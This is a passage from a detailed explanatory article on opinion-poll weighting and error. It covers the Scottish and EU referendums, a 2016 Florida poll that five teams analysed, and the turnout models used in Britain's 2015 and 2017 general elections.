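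Since the 2014 referendum, pollsters have been able to weight independence polls to an earlier independence vote. Panelbase (2015) was doing so by the following summer, and Number Cruncher found that a later Survation poll matched the 44.7% Yes vote exactly among all respondents. The choice of past vote is still disputed. In September 2025, Find Out Now weighted an independence poll to the 2024 general election instead (Surmon, 2025). Some other firms still use recalled referendum vote, but Scot Goes Pop (2026) argues that they should stop because, after twelve years, too many people may misremember how they voted.

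## Britain's 2016 EU referendum and the last-minute adjustments

The United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union on 23 June 2016, by 51.9% to 48.1%. The only earlier vote on membership was in 1975, too long ago to use as a weighting target, so pollsters again weighted to the result of a general election, this time from May 2015. They also kept changing their methods during the campaign, and the final changes raised Remain's share. Their final figures mostly left out undecided voters.

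### Why general-election weights fitted badly

British general elections are mainly contests between left and right, and pollsters had years of practice weighting for them. They used past vote and social grade, which classifies people by occupation from AB (professionals and managers) to DE (the least skilled workers and people living on benefits). Curtice argued in The Conversation that the referendum instead divided social liberals from social conservatives, and that education mattered more than class. Many pollsters did not routinely ask about education.

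ComRes weighted its final telephone poll by social grade but not by education. The poll's tables, in *Daily Mail / ITV News* (2016), show that among people who had picked a side, Remain had the support of 78% of the university-educated and 40% of everyone else, a difference of 38 points. The difference between the middle-class grades (ABC1) and the working-class ones (C2DE) was only 21 points. With a 38-point gap, five extra graduates in every hundred respondents raise Remain's share by almost two points.

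Weighting by past vote was also less useful than usual, because Conservative voters were divided. In the same poll, 2015 Conservative voters favoured Leave by 140 to 116, while Labour voters favoured Remain by 166 to 50. A sample could have the right number of Conservatives but too many from one side of that divide, much as Kellner had said of SNP voters in Scotland. Opinium's *Methodology update*, published during the campaign, described samples with "too many small-c conservatives" despite the right number of Conservative voters.

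YouGov already weighted by age and education combined. Other firms paid more attention to education afterwards, and a House of Lords committee supported this change in 2020, according to UK Parliament's *Performance of polls at US Presidential election shows no room for complacency*.

### Telephone polls against online polls

For much of the campaign, telephone polls showed Remain at about 55% and online polls showed it at about 50%. The difference appeared even within a single firm. BMG ran one poll of each kind between 10 and 15 June and got 53% for Remain by telephone and 44% online, according to the British Polling Council. The two results differed by nine points on Remain's share and 18 points on the margin between Remain and Leave.

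There were two competing explanations. The first came from a comparison of telephone and online polls in February and March by the pollster Populus and Number Cruncher Politics, a website run by the analyst Matt Singh. Number Cruncher Politics' *Updated* attributes about a third of the gap to undecided voters. In February, 18% of the online respondents said they did not know. The March online poll displayed that option less prominently, and the figure fell to 7%, while Remain rose from 39% to 48% of all respondents, close to the 49% in the March telephone poll. But Leave had 45% online and only 35% by telephone, so with undecided voters excluded, Remain was still lower online (52%) than by telephone (58%). Singh and his co-author, James Kanagasooriam, concluded that the two methods reached different people, and that weighting by demographics and past vote did not remove the difference. They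 thought online samples had too few social liberals.

YouGov, which polled online, thought the telephone samples were wrong. Morris (2016), in *Revealed*, pointed out that 44% of Populus' February telephone sample and 46% of its March one had degrees, compared with 27% to 33% of people aged 16 to 65. He estimated that correcting the excess of graduates would cut Remain's lead from 11 points to between one and four in February, and from 14 to between seven and nine in March. YouGov then commissioned a two-week telephone poll, with up to three repeat calls to people who had not answered, and weighted the results by education. Leave led by 39% to 36%, very close to its 40% to 38% lead in a simultaneous online poll.

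Patrick Sturgis, who had led the inquiry into the 2015 election polls, and Will Jennings doubted this explanation in *Can you trust the EU referendum polls?*. They noted that Populus' February online poll had the same excess of graduates as its telephone poll, yet had Leave two points ahead, so graduates could not explain the difference between those two polls. ComRes' final tables also cast doubt on it. About 33% of its telephone respondents were university-educated, which is at the top of YouGov's range but far below 44%. Reducing their share to 27% would lower Remain from 52.7% to about 50.8%, still well above the result.

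Curtice examined several other theories in a report for NatCen, a British social research institute. According to NatCen's *Education, education, education*, he found no sign that Leave supporters were hiding their views from telephone interviewers. Online polls also had lower support for Remain when they offered no "don't know" option. He thought the main cause was probably who took part in the polls, but too few firms recorded respondents' education for him to tell whether graduates were responsible.

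Independent evidence suggested that support for Remain lay between the online and telephone poll estimates. The British Election Study (BES), an academic survey that interviews randomly selected people face to face, had Remain 17 points ahead in mid-2015, including undecided voters. Sturgis and Jennings compared this with average Remain leads of seven points in online polls and 31 points in telephone polls at the time. NatCen then questioned 1,632 members of a randomly recruited panel between mid-May and mid-June 2016. Curtice (2016), in *Which are Right?*, reported 52% for Remain, or 53% after adjusting for turnout, again between the online and telephone figures.

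*How Leave Won the Battle but Remain May Still Win the War* (Curtice, 2016) put Remain's average share in the final polls at 52.5% by telephone and about 50% online, excluding Populus. Remain's actual share was lower than both, so the online polls were closer. NatCen's figure for Remain was four to five points too high. Some of that error may reflect people changing their minds after their interviews, but NatCen still erred in the same direction as the other polls despite its careful sampling.

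### Weighting by social attitudes

Populus and Opinium tried to address the problem directly by weighting on attitudes to subjects such as racial equality and national identity. Compared with the benchmark, the British Election Study (BES), online samples were too socially conservative and telephone samples were too liberal.

Opinium set its targets using a rolling average of the BES answers and the answers from its own polls after all other weighting. It didn't rely on the BES alone because attitudes might have changed since that survey, and people might give more liberal answers when an interviewer is in the room. Suppose 30% of BES respondents were socially liberal, compared with 20% of Opinium's. An equal average would give a target of 25%, so each liberal respondent in Opinium's poll would count as 1.25 people.

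Opinium published the effect of the change on its 31 May poll. Leave was ahead by 43% to 40% under the old method, and Remain was ahead by 43% to 41% under the new one. Without undecided voters, Remain's share rose from 48.2% to 51.2%. The change also hid most of a shift away from Remain. Remain had been on 52.4% in the previous poll, under the old weights, so the published figures showed a fall of about one point, while the old method would have shown a fall of about four. Opinium acknowledged that its numbers gave a misleading impression of stability.

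Part of the compromise target comes from the sample it is supposed to correct, so if the sample is too conservative, the target will be too. Relying entirely on the BES would avoid this problem but make the poll depend on a survey conducted a year earlier.

In *The online polls were RIGHT, and other lessons from the referendum* (Sayers, 2016), YouGov's editor-in-chief objected to weighting by social attitudes. He argued that attitudes to the EU are themselves social attitudes, so a pollster might as well weight to an earlier measure of referendum opinion. He blamed the method for Populus' final figure of 55% for Remain, the least accurate of all, and said the Remain campaign's private polling had used it too.

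Sayers worked for a competitor, and the final polls only partly support him. Opinium also weighted by attitudes, and its 49% for Remain was the most accurate figure in the British Polling Council's table. Curtice attributed two to three points of Populus' figure to its treatment of turnout and undecided voters, which leaves 52% to 53% before those steps. That is still too high, so its sample or its attitude weights may also have contributed to the error. YouGov itself used a BES-based target for how much attention people paid to politics. Political attention is less closely related to the referendum than views on race or national identity, but its target is also a survey estimate that can't be checked against an official count. The more closely an attitude predicts the vote, the more weighting by it can improve a poll, and the more error a wrong target can introduce.

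### The changes in the final week

On polling day Curtice warned that some of the apparent recovery in Remain's support came from changes in pollsters' methods. Several firms had changed how they handled turnout or undecided voters, or had extended their polls to Northern Ireland, and every late change he listed helped Remain.

| Firm | Method | Final Remain share | Effect of late adjustment on Remain share |
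|---|---|---|---|
| Populus | Online | 55% | +2 to +3 |
| ORB | Telephone | 54% | +2 |
| ComRes | Telephone | 54% | +1 |
| Ipsos MORI | Telephone | 52% | +1 |
| YouGov | Online | 51% | +1 |
| Survation | Telephone | 51% | None listed |
| Opinium | Online | 49% | None listed |
| TNS | Online | 49% | +3 |
| Result | | 48.1% | |

Populus had no earlier poll to compare, so its figure is the change its adjustments made within the final poll. TNS published 41% for Remain and 43% for Leave with undecided voters included, and excluding them gives its 49% for Remain.

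After the result, Curtice wrote in The Conversation that the eight final polls had averaged 52% for Remain. The average would have been 50% if the firms had kept their earlier methods and Populus had not made its adjustments. The changes roughly doubled the polls' overestimate of Remain's share, from about two points to about four, and the error on the lead, from about four points to about eight.

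The effects in the table add up to somewhat less, raising the average across eight polls by only about 1.3 points. Rounding could explain part of the difference, and Curtice mentioned other changes earlier in the campaign. The adjustments therefore account for between a third and a half of the error.

Pollsters had reasons for these adjustments. Morris had written in May that referendums often swing toward the status quo at the end, and that graduates, who favoured Remain, were more likely to vote. In Scotland's referendum, giving most of the undecided voters to the status quo would have improved the final polls, but similar decisions made the final polls less accurate in 2016.

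Sturgis and Jennings had also worried about changing methods mid-campaign. Before the vote, a pollster has little to judge a new method against except other recent polls, and this can draw firms' results together even if no one means to copy. Results still varied widely in the final week, with Remain anywhere from 49% to 55%.

### Three final polls, step by step

The published tables for three of these polls show in more detail what the adjustments did. They also record how many people said they were certain to vote, so we can calculate the result under a much cruder turnout rule.

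| Remain share, undecided excluded | Opinium | YouGov | ComRes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 46.8% | 51.3% | 52.7% |
| After weighting | 49.2% | 50.8% | 52.7% |
| After weighting, certain to vote only | 47.5% | 49.6% | 51.2% |
| Published | 49% | 51% | 54% |

Opinium (2016) interviewed 1,255 Remain and 1,426 Leave supporters, and weighting changed these counts to 1,317 and 1,362. Remain's share in the referendum was about 1.3 points above the poll's raw figure and 1.1 points below its weighted figure. The sampling margin on the share was nearly two points, so this one poll cannot show whether weighting helped.

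Opinium's attitude weights were substantial: it counted 960 socially conservative respondents as 760 and 648 socially liberal ones as 796. But age had a larger effect on the final figure, because Opinium counted 530 people aged 18 to 34, who strongly favoured Remain, as 865. If every age group is returned to its raw size and the weighted answers within each group are kept, Remain falls to about 47.2%, so age explains roughly two points of the 2.4-point increase. The other weights partly cancelled out. For instance, counting more social liberals raised Remain, while counting 1,084 working-class respondents as 1,397 probably lowered it.

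Weighting hardly changed YouGov's figure. Many of its weights were also large, but their effects almost completely cancelled out. YouGov (2016) counted 312 women over 65 as 425, 324 men aged 25 to 50 with little education as 213, and 136 people who followed politics closely and identified with a newer party as only 70. The published 51% also included undecided voters who leaned one way when pressed, and removing them lowers the weighted share from 50.8% to about 50.2%. YouGov also gave less weight to people who had not voted in 2015, but this barely changed the rounded total.

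ComRes' headline figures, 48% to 42% with 11% undecided and then 54% to 46%, are easy to misread. The first pair already includes the firm's turnout model. Most of the rise from 48% to 54% comes from removing the undecided, since 48% to 42% is the same as 53% to 47% among people who had chosen a side. ComRes' own summary, *Daily Mail / ITV News EU Referendum Poll*, called 54% to 46% a four-point lead, but the lead is eight points.

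Measured on a consistent basis, ComRes had Remain on 52.7% both before and after weighting, 53.2% after the turnout model and 54.0% after reallocating some of the undecided. The turnout model added only half a point, but it changed the makeup of the sample drastically. It cut the weighted number of respondents in the DE social grades from 246 to 84 while barely changing the number in the AB grades, from 276 to 269, which helped Remain. It also cut the 18-to-24 group from 118 to 53, which helped Leave.

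ComRes then used undecided respondents' views on the economy to assign them to a side. It gave the equivalent of 19 to Remain and seven to Leave, and dropped the other 50. The choice of question probably mattered, because the economy was Remain's strongest subject. Among the roughly 150 people still undecided in YouGov's final poll, 9% thought leaving would make Britain worse off and 3% thought better off. But when YouGov made them choose between full control of immigration and free trade with the EU, 53% chose control. A rule based on that question might have assigned slightly more of them to Leave.

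Counting only people who said they were certain to vote would have made all three polls more accurate. In ComRes' poll, 84% of Leave supporters said they were certain to vote, compared with 79% of Remain supporters. Counting only those people would have lowered Remain to 51.2%, whereas the firm's turnout model raised it to 53.2%. The two turnout rules produce results two points apart from the same interviews, which is more than the 1.3-point gap between ComRes' raw and published figures.

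Before the referendum, the cruder rule was not obviously better. In the ComRes and Opinium polls, 77% to 78% of all adults said they were certain to vote, but turnout was 72.2% of registered voters. Pollsters had good evidence from general elections for discounting such answers, but turnout in those elections followed a different pattern.

### Turnout and the rest of the error

Without the adjustments in Curtice's comparison, the polls would still have overestimated Remain by about two points. A late swing to Leave is an unlikely explanation. YouGov (2016) questioned its final respondents again on polling day and found a small movement toward Remain, which took its figure to 52%. Ipsos MORI's much smaller polling-day survey also found Remain gaining. Unless the people who answered again were unusual, opinion was moving toward Remain.

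Turnout is a more promising explanation. The referendum drew about 33.6 million votes, 2.8 million more than the 2015 election. Number Cruncher Politics' *It's the unlikely voters wot won it* (2016) reports Singh's conclusion that the net effect of these extra votes entirely explained why Leave did better than expected. This is hard to accept as an explanation for the whole polling error, because about 95% of the extra votes would have had to go to Leave to bring Remain down from 52% to 48.1%. Bringing it down from 50% would have required about 73%, which is much more plausible. The calculation is only a guide, because some 2015 voters stayed at home, so there were more than 2.8 million new voters.

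NatCen's *New research shows Leave were better at getting their vote out* also supports this with a survey after the referendum, though 83% of its panel appeared to have voted, well above the official turnout. Sayers thought differences in turnout had added a point or two to Leave. A turnout model based on 2015 behaviour would have missed this effect or made the error worse. NatCen's pre-referendum model added a point to Remain because graduates had been more likely to vote in 2015. Singh's lesson for pollsters in *The 2.8 Million Non-Voters Who Delivered Brexit* is that "unlikely voters matter too".

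Turnout probably does not explain everything. ComRes had Remain three points too high even among people certain to vote, while the equivalent figures for Opinium and YouGov were much closer to the result. This fits the long-running difference between telephone and online polls, and suggests that some telephone samples had an excess of Remain supporters that the usual weighting could not correct.

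### What forecasters made of the result

Singh's forecast gave Leave a 25% chance. Betting markets were often more confident in Remain. Their odds against Leave went as long as 5 to 1, or about a 17% chance of Leave winning, and briefly reached 16 to 1 on polling day. One result cannot show that 25% was wrong, since events with a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time.

Number Cruncher Politics' *Referendum reflection* divides Singh's failed forecast into three steps: averaging the polls, estimating true support from that average, and projecting any change before the vote. Singh defended the last step because polls did record a late gain for Remain. The average had Remain at about 51.4%, 3.3 points too high, and he concluded that the main mistake was in the second step, where he had not expected the polls to have the wrong side ahead. He also said that no sensible average of the final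 polls would have put Leave ahead. That seems right for the published figures, but Curtice's comparison shows that the same polls would have pointed to a tie without the pollsters' recent changes in method.

The forecast's 25% implies a rough allowance for error. If the forecast had been centred on 51.4%, with normally distributed errors, the standard deviation on Remain's share would have been about 2.1 points. An error of 3.3 points or more in either direction would then happen about one time in nine. Singh expected a further move toward Remain, so his centre was probably higher and his allowance for error somewhat larger. Either way, his forecast allowed for an error of this size.

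A bolder interpretation appeared less than three weeks after the vote. Clarke, Goodwin and Whiteley (2016), in *Leave was always in the lead*, analysed 121 polls from 11 January to 22 June and concluded that Leave had probably been ahead throughout. Their model treats each poll as

poll result = true support on that day + the firm's usual bias + random error,

and lets true support drift from one day to the next. It estimated that YouGov overstated Remain by 3.2 points, TNS by 2.2 and ComRes by 6.7. After removing these biases, Leave's lead ranged from 0.4 points on 4 February to 13.2 on 12 June.

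The polls alone cannot support that conclusion, because they would fit equally well if true support for Remain were three points higher every day and every firm's bias towards Remain were three points lower. Every firm's estimated bias favoured Remain, which makes sense only if the model measured the biases against the referendum result. The eight firms for which the article gives figures overstated Remain by an average of 4.7 points. If the model had been run before the vote on the assumption that those firms were right on average, it would have put Remain 4.7 points higher on every date and about nine points ahead on 4 February. Clarke and colleagues suggested that observers who used such models might not have been surprised by the result, but the correction that put Leave ahead was available only after the vote.

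The model also assumes that each firm's bias stayed constant from January to June. If late adjustments raised Remain's share in the final polls, those polls were more biased than the winter ones, and applying the same correction to both could make Remain's support look too low at the start of the year. Raising Remain's share by only 0.2 points would eliminate Leave's lead on 4 February.

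## One Florida poll analysed by five teams in 2016

The pollsters in the Scottish and EU referendums interviewed different people, so it was hard to tell how much of their disagreement came from weighting and how much from recruitment. In September 2016 *The New York Times* ran an experiment that removed differences in recruitment. The *Times* and Siena College had just polled Florida ahead of the presidential election between Hillary Clinton, the Democrat, and Donald Trump, the Republican. Nate Cohn, who covered polling for the *Times*, sent the raw data to four outside teams and asked each to estimate the lead using whatever method it chose.

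The poll reached 867 likely voters by telephone between 10 and 14 September, using a commercial list of registered voters. Siena Research Institute's *New York Times Upshot/Siena College Florida Poll* (2016) put Clinton on 41%, Trump on 40%, the Libertarian Gary Johnson on 9% and Jill Stein of the Green Party on 2%. Clinton and Trump tied at 43% in a second question that offered only the two of them, according to Siena Research Institute's *New York Times Upshot* (2016).

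Charles Franklin, who runs a poll at Marquette University's law school, estimated from the same interviews that Clinton was three points ahead. Patrick Ruffini, a Republican pollster, had her ahead by one, and Margie Omero, Robert Green and Adam Rosenblatt had her ahead by four. The fourth team, the researchers Sam Corbett-Davies, David Rothschild and Andrew Gelman, had Trump ahead by one. *Trump +1 in Florida* (Gelman, 2016) lists these results and explains how Gelman's team reached its own.

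### What the teams did differently

Cohn's article about the experiment, *We Gave Four Good Pollsters the Same Raw Data* (2016), describes the main choices.

| Team | Clinton lead | Source of weighting targets | Used party registration | Chose likely voters by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omero, Green and Rosenblatt | +4 | Voter file | Yes | Stated intention |
| Franklin | +3 | Census | No | Stated intention |
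| Ruffini | +1 | Voter file | Yes | Voting history |
| The Times and Siena | +1 | Voter file | Yes | Both |
| Corbett-Davies, Rothschild and Gelman | −1 | Voter file | Yes | Voting history |

A voter file is a state's list of registered voters, usually cleaned up and resold by a private company. It records which elections each person voted in, though not for whom, and in many states, including Florida, the party they registered with. According to Pew Research Center (2016), public pollsters usually dialled random numbers and asked people whether they would vote, while campaign pollsters worked from voter files and looked up whether people had voted before. Franklin followed the public pollsters' approach. The Times had drawn its sample from a voter file, so the other teams could use the campaign approach.

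Pollsters have a good reason to use the voter file in an election poll. Ghitza and Gelman (2020), in *Voter Registration Databases and MRP*, point out that the census has no information on voting or registration, so it is a poor source of targets for an electorate. But even with the voter file, the pollster has to predict which registered voters will turn out.

Four of the teams used conventional weights, while Gelman's team used MRP.

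### Party registration

Gelman attributed his team's result mainly to party registration. The sample contained more registered Democrats than the team expected among Florida's voters. The team based that expectation on who voted in 2012, adjusted for likely changes in the electorate by 2016.

Party registration is an official record, so its distribution among past voters is known. Party identification is different because it is how people describe themselves to a pollster. Gelman said using both would probably have been better, but his team wanted to avoid the work of estimating how the two overlapped.

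A small change in the party balance has a large effect on the lead. In Siena's tables, Clinton led by 77 points among Democrats, and Trump led by 78 among Republicans. Replacing Democrats with Republicans in 1% of the electorate therefore lowers Clinton's lead by about 1.55 points. Switching 1.3% of the electorate, or about 11 of the 867 respondents, would produce the two-point difference between Siena's estimate and that of Gelman's team. Switching about 28 respondents would produce the whole five-point range. These figures use party identification, and registered Democrats in Florida may have been less loyal to Clinton than people who called themselves Democrats, so the number of respondents needed could be somewhat higher.

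*Why Polls Can Differ* (2016), a blog post about the experiment, notes that each of the five teams also assumed a different racial mix for the electorate. Clinton led by 78 points among Black voters and trailed by 21 among white voters, so raising the white share of the electorate by one point and lowering the Black share by one point cuts her lead by about one point.

Gelman's explanation can't be complete, however, because three of the other four teams also weighted by party registration. A more likely explanation is that the teams used different targets. A pollster can match the sample to the party registration of everyone on the voter file and then apply a turnout model, so the party balance among likely voters depends on that model. Gelman's team matched its estimates directly to the party balance it expected among people who would vote. Both methods weight by party registration, but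 they can produce different electorates.

### Voting history

The two teams that relied on respondents' stated intention to vote had Clinton ahead by an average of 3.5 points, while the two that relied on voting history had a tie on average. The Times and Siena combined the two kinds of information and had Clinton ahead by 1 point. Siena weighted each respondent by their probability of voting, based on what they said and how often they had voted before.

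The most useful comparison is between Ruffini and Omero's team. Both used conventional weights, took their targets from the voter file and included party registration, but Ruffini used voting history to estimate turnout, while Omero's team used stated intention. Their estimates of the lead were three points apart. Other differences in method may explain some of that gap, but it is larger than the two-point gap between Ruffini and Gelman's team, who both used voting history.

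Research available at the time supported using voting history to predict turnout. Ghitza and Gelman cite a 2011 study by Rogers and Aida, which compared people's predictions of whether they would vote with official records and found that past voting predicted turnout substantially better. Pew Research Center tested turnout models on 2,424 registered voters interviewed before and after the 2014 congressional elections. Nearly all the models gave more accurate forecasts once Pew added voting records. Echelon Insights, Ruffini's firm, later made the same case to other pollsters, noting that people "flake in" as well as "flake out", meaning that some who don't expect to vote end up voting.

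This evidence comes from ordinary elections, in which the same people tend to vote each time. The EU referendum three months earlier had brought out many people who rarely voted, and a pollster could reasonably have worried that Trump would do the same. Combining both kinds of information, as Siena did, is a sensible compromise, although the pollster still has to decide how much weight to give each.

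### How large is a five-point range?

Cohn concluded that the stated margin of error comes nowhere near the total error in a poll. The Florida poll's stated margin was 3.3 points, which is exactly what the textbook formula gives for 867 people chosen at random:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 867) = 3.3 points.

So the figure doesn't account for weighting or the choice of weights. It also applies to one candidate's share, and the corresponding margin for the lead is about six points.

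Gelman was surprised that the estimates differed by so much, but then decided the variation was modest. The five leads have a standard deviation of about two points, equivalent to about one point on a candidate's share.

His arithmetic is right, and the standard deviation is a better summary than the range. Adding more teams tends to widen the range even if they disagree no more than the first five did. Five draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two points would span 4.7 points on average, and ten draws would span 6.2. But five results are too few to measure a standard deviation well. If Cohn had picked the teams at random from all competent pollsters, which he didn't, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation would run from 1.2 to 5.6 points.

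Gelman was mostly describing how much the teams disagreed, while Cohn was concerned with how far a poll can be from the truth. Five teams could agree perfectly and all be wrong because of shared error. Even a modest disagreement matters in a close race, and here it changed which candidate was ahead.

Cohn's broader claim is well supported, though less so for presidential elections than for others. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018), by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Gelman and colleagues, compared 4,221 state polls from the last three weeks of 608 campaigns with the results. The typical error on a candidate's share of the two-party vote was 3.5 points, about twice what the stated margins implied. For presidential polls it was 2.5 points, compared with 2.0 for perfectly random samples of the same size. The textbook 95% interval contained the result in 88% of presidential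 polls but only 73% of Senate polls. Gelman agreed in a January 2026 discussion on Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science that "twice the stated margin" was a convenient summary of the study but would be a poor general rule, because larger samples do not reduce bias.

One reader of Gelman's post argued that the difference between the highest and lowest estimates was almost certainly not statistically significant. The usual test assumes separate samples, but these estimates came from the same people, so much of the sampling error cancels out when one estimate is subtracted from another. Another reader, Dean Eckles, asked whether the methods would still disagree if the sample were enormous. Some methods might simply be noisier than others, in which case their estimates would converge as the sample grew. Estimates based on different assumptions about who will vote would still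 differ, however many people the pollster interviewed. Eckles suggested a formal test and suspected that Gelman's team would still differ from the rest.

Daily Kos' *A fascinating look inside the making of a poll* concluded that five-point differences in the lead between pollsters are normal and that readers should look at averages. This is good advice when pollsters have interviewed different people, but these five estimates all use the same 867 respondents. Averaging them gives Clinton a lead of 1.6 points but doesn't reduce the sampling error much.

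### Why the raw data is not a neutral baseline

One reader complained that Cohn's article had not given the unweighted result. Another wondered whether pollsters were putting a "thumb on the scale" for Clinton. Gelman replied that the metaphor didn't fit, because there is typically "no reasonable unadjusted number" and pollsters have to make some adjustment. On that view, the unweighted result is not a neutral baseline for judging the five estimates.

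An unweighted count also depends on choices. It treats every respondent as equally likely to vote, which is unrealistic, and keeps whatever party balance the phone calls produce. In Florida, that would have left too many registered Democrats in the sample. Gelman (2021), in *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting*, says raw samples consistently differ from the voting population in age, sex, ethnicity and party registration. AAPOR's later test on 2024 polls supports him, since the unweighted samples were further from the result on average than the weighted ones.

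Raw results are still worth publishing because they show how much the weights change the estimate. In Scotland, they helped Curtice see that some firms were finding more Yes voters before weighting. But the Florida estimate closest to the raw figure would not have been the most objective.

### What the election result can show

Trump won Florida by 49.0% to 47.8%, a lead of 1.2 points, according to The Green Papers' *Florida 2016 General Election*. The estimates of the margin were off by 0.2 points for Gelman's team, 2.2 for both Ruffini and the Times, 4.2 for Franklin and 5.2 for Omero's team.

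The poll took place eight weeks before the vote, so the election result doesn't show that Gelman's team had the best method. Siena Research Institute's second *New York Times Upshot/Siena College Florida Poll* (2016), from 25 to 27 October, used the same method and had Trump ahead by 46% to 42%. Johnson had dropped from 9% to 4%. The margin had therefore moved five points toward Trump, as much as the whole range of estimates in the experiment. The shift might have been real or due to chance, since the margin of error on the change between the two polls is nearly nine points.

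Late decisions alone could reverse the ranking. AAPOR's *2016 Election Polling Report* estimates that about 13% of Florida's voters decided in the final week or so and favoured Trump by 17 points, which added about 2.2 points to his lead. If they had split evenly, Clinton would have won by about one point, the same margin that Ruffini and the Times had estimated in September. This doesn't prove that Clinton was one point ahead in September, but such a lead is as plausible as the assumption that nothing changed.

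Chance could also have favoured one method. Even the worst of the five estimates was within the six-point margin of sampling error on the lead. If the 867 respondents were slightly too favourable to Clinton for reasons the weights couldn't correct, a method that leaned too far toward Trump would have looked the most accurate. A proper test would apply all five methods to many polls taken shortly before many different elections, including some in which the polls underestimated the Democrats.

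The day after the election, Gelman wrote in *Explanations for that shocking 2% shift* (2016) that he hadn't taken his team's Florida estimate too seriously because it was just one poll, "but maybe I should've". Nationally, Trump's share of the two-party vote was about two points higher than in the polls. In Florida, the team's estimate of the lead differed from the average of the other four teams' estimates by 3.25 points, which is about 1.6 points of vote share, so Gelman suggested that better adjustment for party could explain most of the national error.

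That would be a lot to infer from one state, and there is other evidence against it. In the comments on the same post, Gelman noted that YouGov and some other pollsters had adjusted for party identification in 2016 and still overestimated Clinton. He later wrote that in 2020 even the polls that adjusted for both demographics and partisanship were off by about two points on average.

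## Britain's 2015 and 2017 elections and the turnout correction

In Florida, five teams weighted one sample. Britain's general elections of May 2015 and June 2017 allow a similar comparison for the whole polling industry, because John Curtice looked at the average raw result of the final polls in both years. The 2015 polls pointed to a hung parliament, in which no party has a majority, but the Conservatives won a majority. Pollsters then changed their methods. In 2017 the polls pointed to another Conservative majority, but the party lost its majority.

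### The raw and published results in 2015

On average, the final polls in 2015 put the Conservatives and Labour at 34% each. The Conservatives won by 37.8% to 31.2% in Great Britain, a lead of 6.6 points. Curtice reported in The Conversation that the raw figures, averaged across the companies, showed exactly the same outcome as the published, adjusted ones, so both understated the Conservative lead by more than six points.

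The British Polling Council and the MRS commissioned an inquiry chaired by Patrick Sturgis. In *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls*, Sturgis, Baker and colleagues (2016) concluded that the samples had contained too many Labour voters and too few Conservatives, and that weighting had done little to correct this. They had individual responses from all nine council members that polled the election and could reproduce the published figures, so faulty arithmetic did not cause the polling error.

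The inquiry reached this conclusion partly by elimination. Several firms had questioned their respondents again after the vote, and the answers suggested a late swing of about one point at most. Turnout did not explain the error either. When the inquiry recalculated the results using only respondents who later said they had voted, the Conservative lead still ranged from −2.1 to +0.5 points, where a minus sign means that Labour was ahead.

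More direct evidence came from two surveys that interviewed randomly selected people in person after the election. The BES found a Conservative lead of seven points, and the British Social Attitudes survey found one of six. Their respondents already knew the result, and some may have falsely claimed to have voted for the winner. But when the pollsters questioned their own respondents again after the result was known, the answers were hardly more accurate than before.

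Sturgis and colleagues also weighted the firms' samples in the same way, by sex, age, region and 2010 vote. The Conservative leads then ranged from −4 to +2 points, so even the largest was more than four points below the lead in the election result.

These weights failed because the people polled in each group were unrepresentative of that group. For example, the polls clearly understated the Conservative lead among people aged 45 to 64, and weighting by age cannot correct this. A small gap between the raw and adjusted results therefore doesn't show that a sample is representative. The sample may just have been close to its weighting targets, or the effects of different weights may have cancelled out, as they did in YouGov's final EU referendum poll.

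The published leads, from −2 to +1, were closer together than the leads under common weights. The inquiry thought that herding may have contributed to this, with pollsters choosing methods, or deciding what to publish, in ways that made their results more alike than chance would. Survation conducted a telephone poll the day before the election that put the Conservatives ahead by 37% to 31%, but didn't publish it until after the vote. The inquiry suspected that the poll's accuracy was partly luck, since all the interviews took place within six hours.

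### How missing non-voters distort the weights

Poll samples may have included too many Labour voters partly because they included too few non-voters. *Twilight of the Polls* (2018), a review of research on polling errors, illustrates this with an invented electorate that is half young and half old. Half of the young people vote, and 80% of those voters choose Labour. Among the old, 80% vote, and 75% of those voters choose the Conservatives, who win the election by 54% to 46%.

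Suppose that everyone who votes answers polls and nobody else does. The raw result is then exactly right, but only 38% of the sample is young. A pollster who weights the young up to half of the sample, their true share of the population, puts Labour ahead by 52.5% to 47.5%. This moves the lead by almost 13 points in the wrong direction, because the weighting counts young voters more heavily to make up for young people who didn't vote.

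A turnout model can correct this error. If the pollster multiplies each young respondent's weight by 0.5 and each old respondent's by 0.8, to match turnout in the two groups, the poll is right again. The multipliers understate these respondents' chance of voting, since all of them will vote, but they offset the earlier mistake. The correction fails if turnout patterns change or if the pollster recruits the missing non-voters.

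| Conservative lead in the invented electorate | Actual result | Poll weighted by age | Poll weighted by age and turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only voters answer | +7.7 | −5.0 | +7.7 |
| Only voters answer, and turnout among the young rises to 65% | +0.7 | −5.0 | +7.7 |
| Non-voters also answer, and say they will not vote | +7.7 | +7.7 | +19.1 |

In the last row, the pollster allows for non-voters twice, first by leaving them out and then by applying the multipliers.

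### The new turnout models

The inquiry did not blame turnout weighting for the 2015 error, but it recommended that pollsters review how they estimated turnout, because they relied too much on what people said about whether they would vote. The next election came three years early, and during the campaign the British Polling Council's *How Have The Polls Changed Since 2015?* described what each firm had changed.

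ComRes used local turnout and demographic data to estimate how likely people of each age and social grade were to vote, and weighted respondents accordingly. ICM weighted its samples so that expected turnout in each age group and social grade matched 2015. Kantar, formerly TNS, combined people's stated intentions with their age and whether they had voted in 2015. Ipsos MORI still relied on respondents' statements but tightened its rule, counting only people who rated their likelihood of voting at nine or ten out of ten and excluding those who said they voted only sometimes, rarely or never.

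YouGov focused on recruiting people less interested in politics. It still used respondents' stated likelihood of voting, but halved the weight of people who had not voted in 2015. Survation kept its 2015 methods.

ComRes calculated that its turnout model would have given the Conservatives a five-point lead in its final 2015 poll, instead of the one-point lead it published. It concluded that turnout, rather than sampling, was the critical factor. But a turnout model can produce the right answer by offsetting a bad sample, as the invented electorate shows.

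Some firms made other changes that could affect the lead. ICM assumed that people who gave neither a voting intention nor a past vote were 20% more likely to vote Conservative and 20% less likely to vote Labour. Opinium halved the weight of people who planned to vote for a party but disapproved of its leader.

Pollsters had good reason to worry about overstating Labour, since the final polls had done so at all but two general elections since 1979. But Martin Boon of ICM said in Prospect's *What's really happening with Labour in the polls* that "nobody really understands why the samples were unrepresentative", and warned that pollsters might therefore be fixing the wrong problem.

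### Eleven polls with and without turnout weights

Two days before the 2017 vote, *Who will turnout and who will not?* (Sturgis and Jennings, 2017) compared eleven recent polls before and after turnout weighting. The "before" figures already include demographic and past-vote weights, so they are not raw results. The last column of the table adds the firms' final polls, as listed by the British Polling Council.

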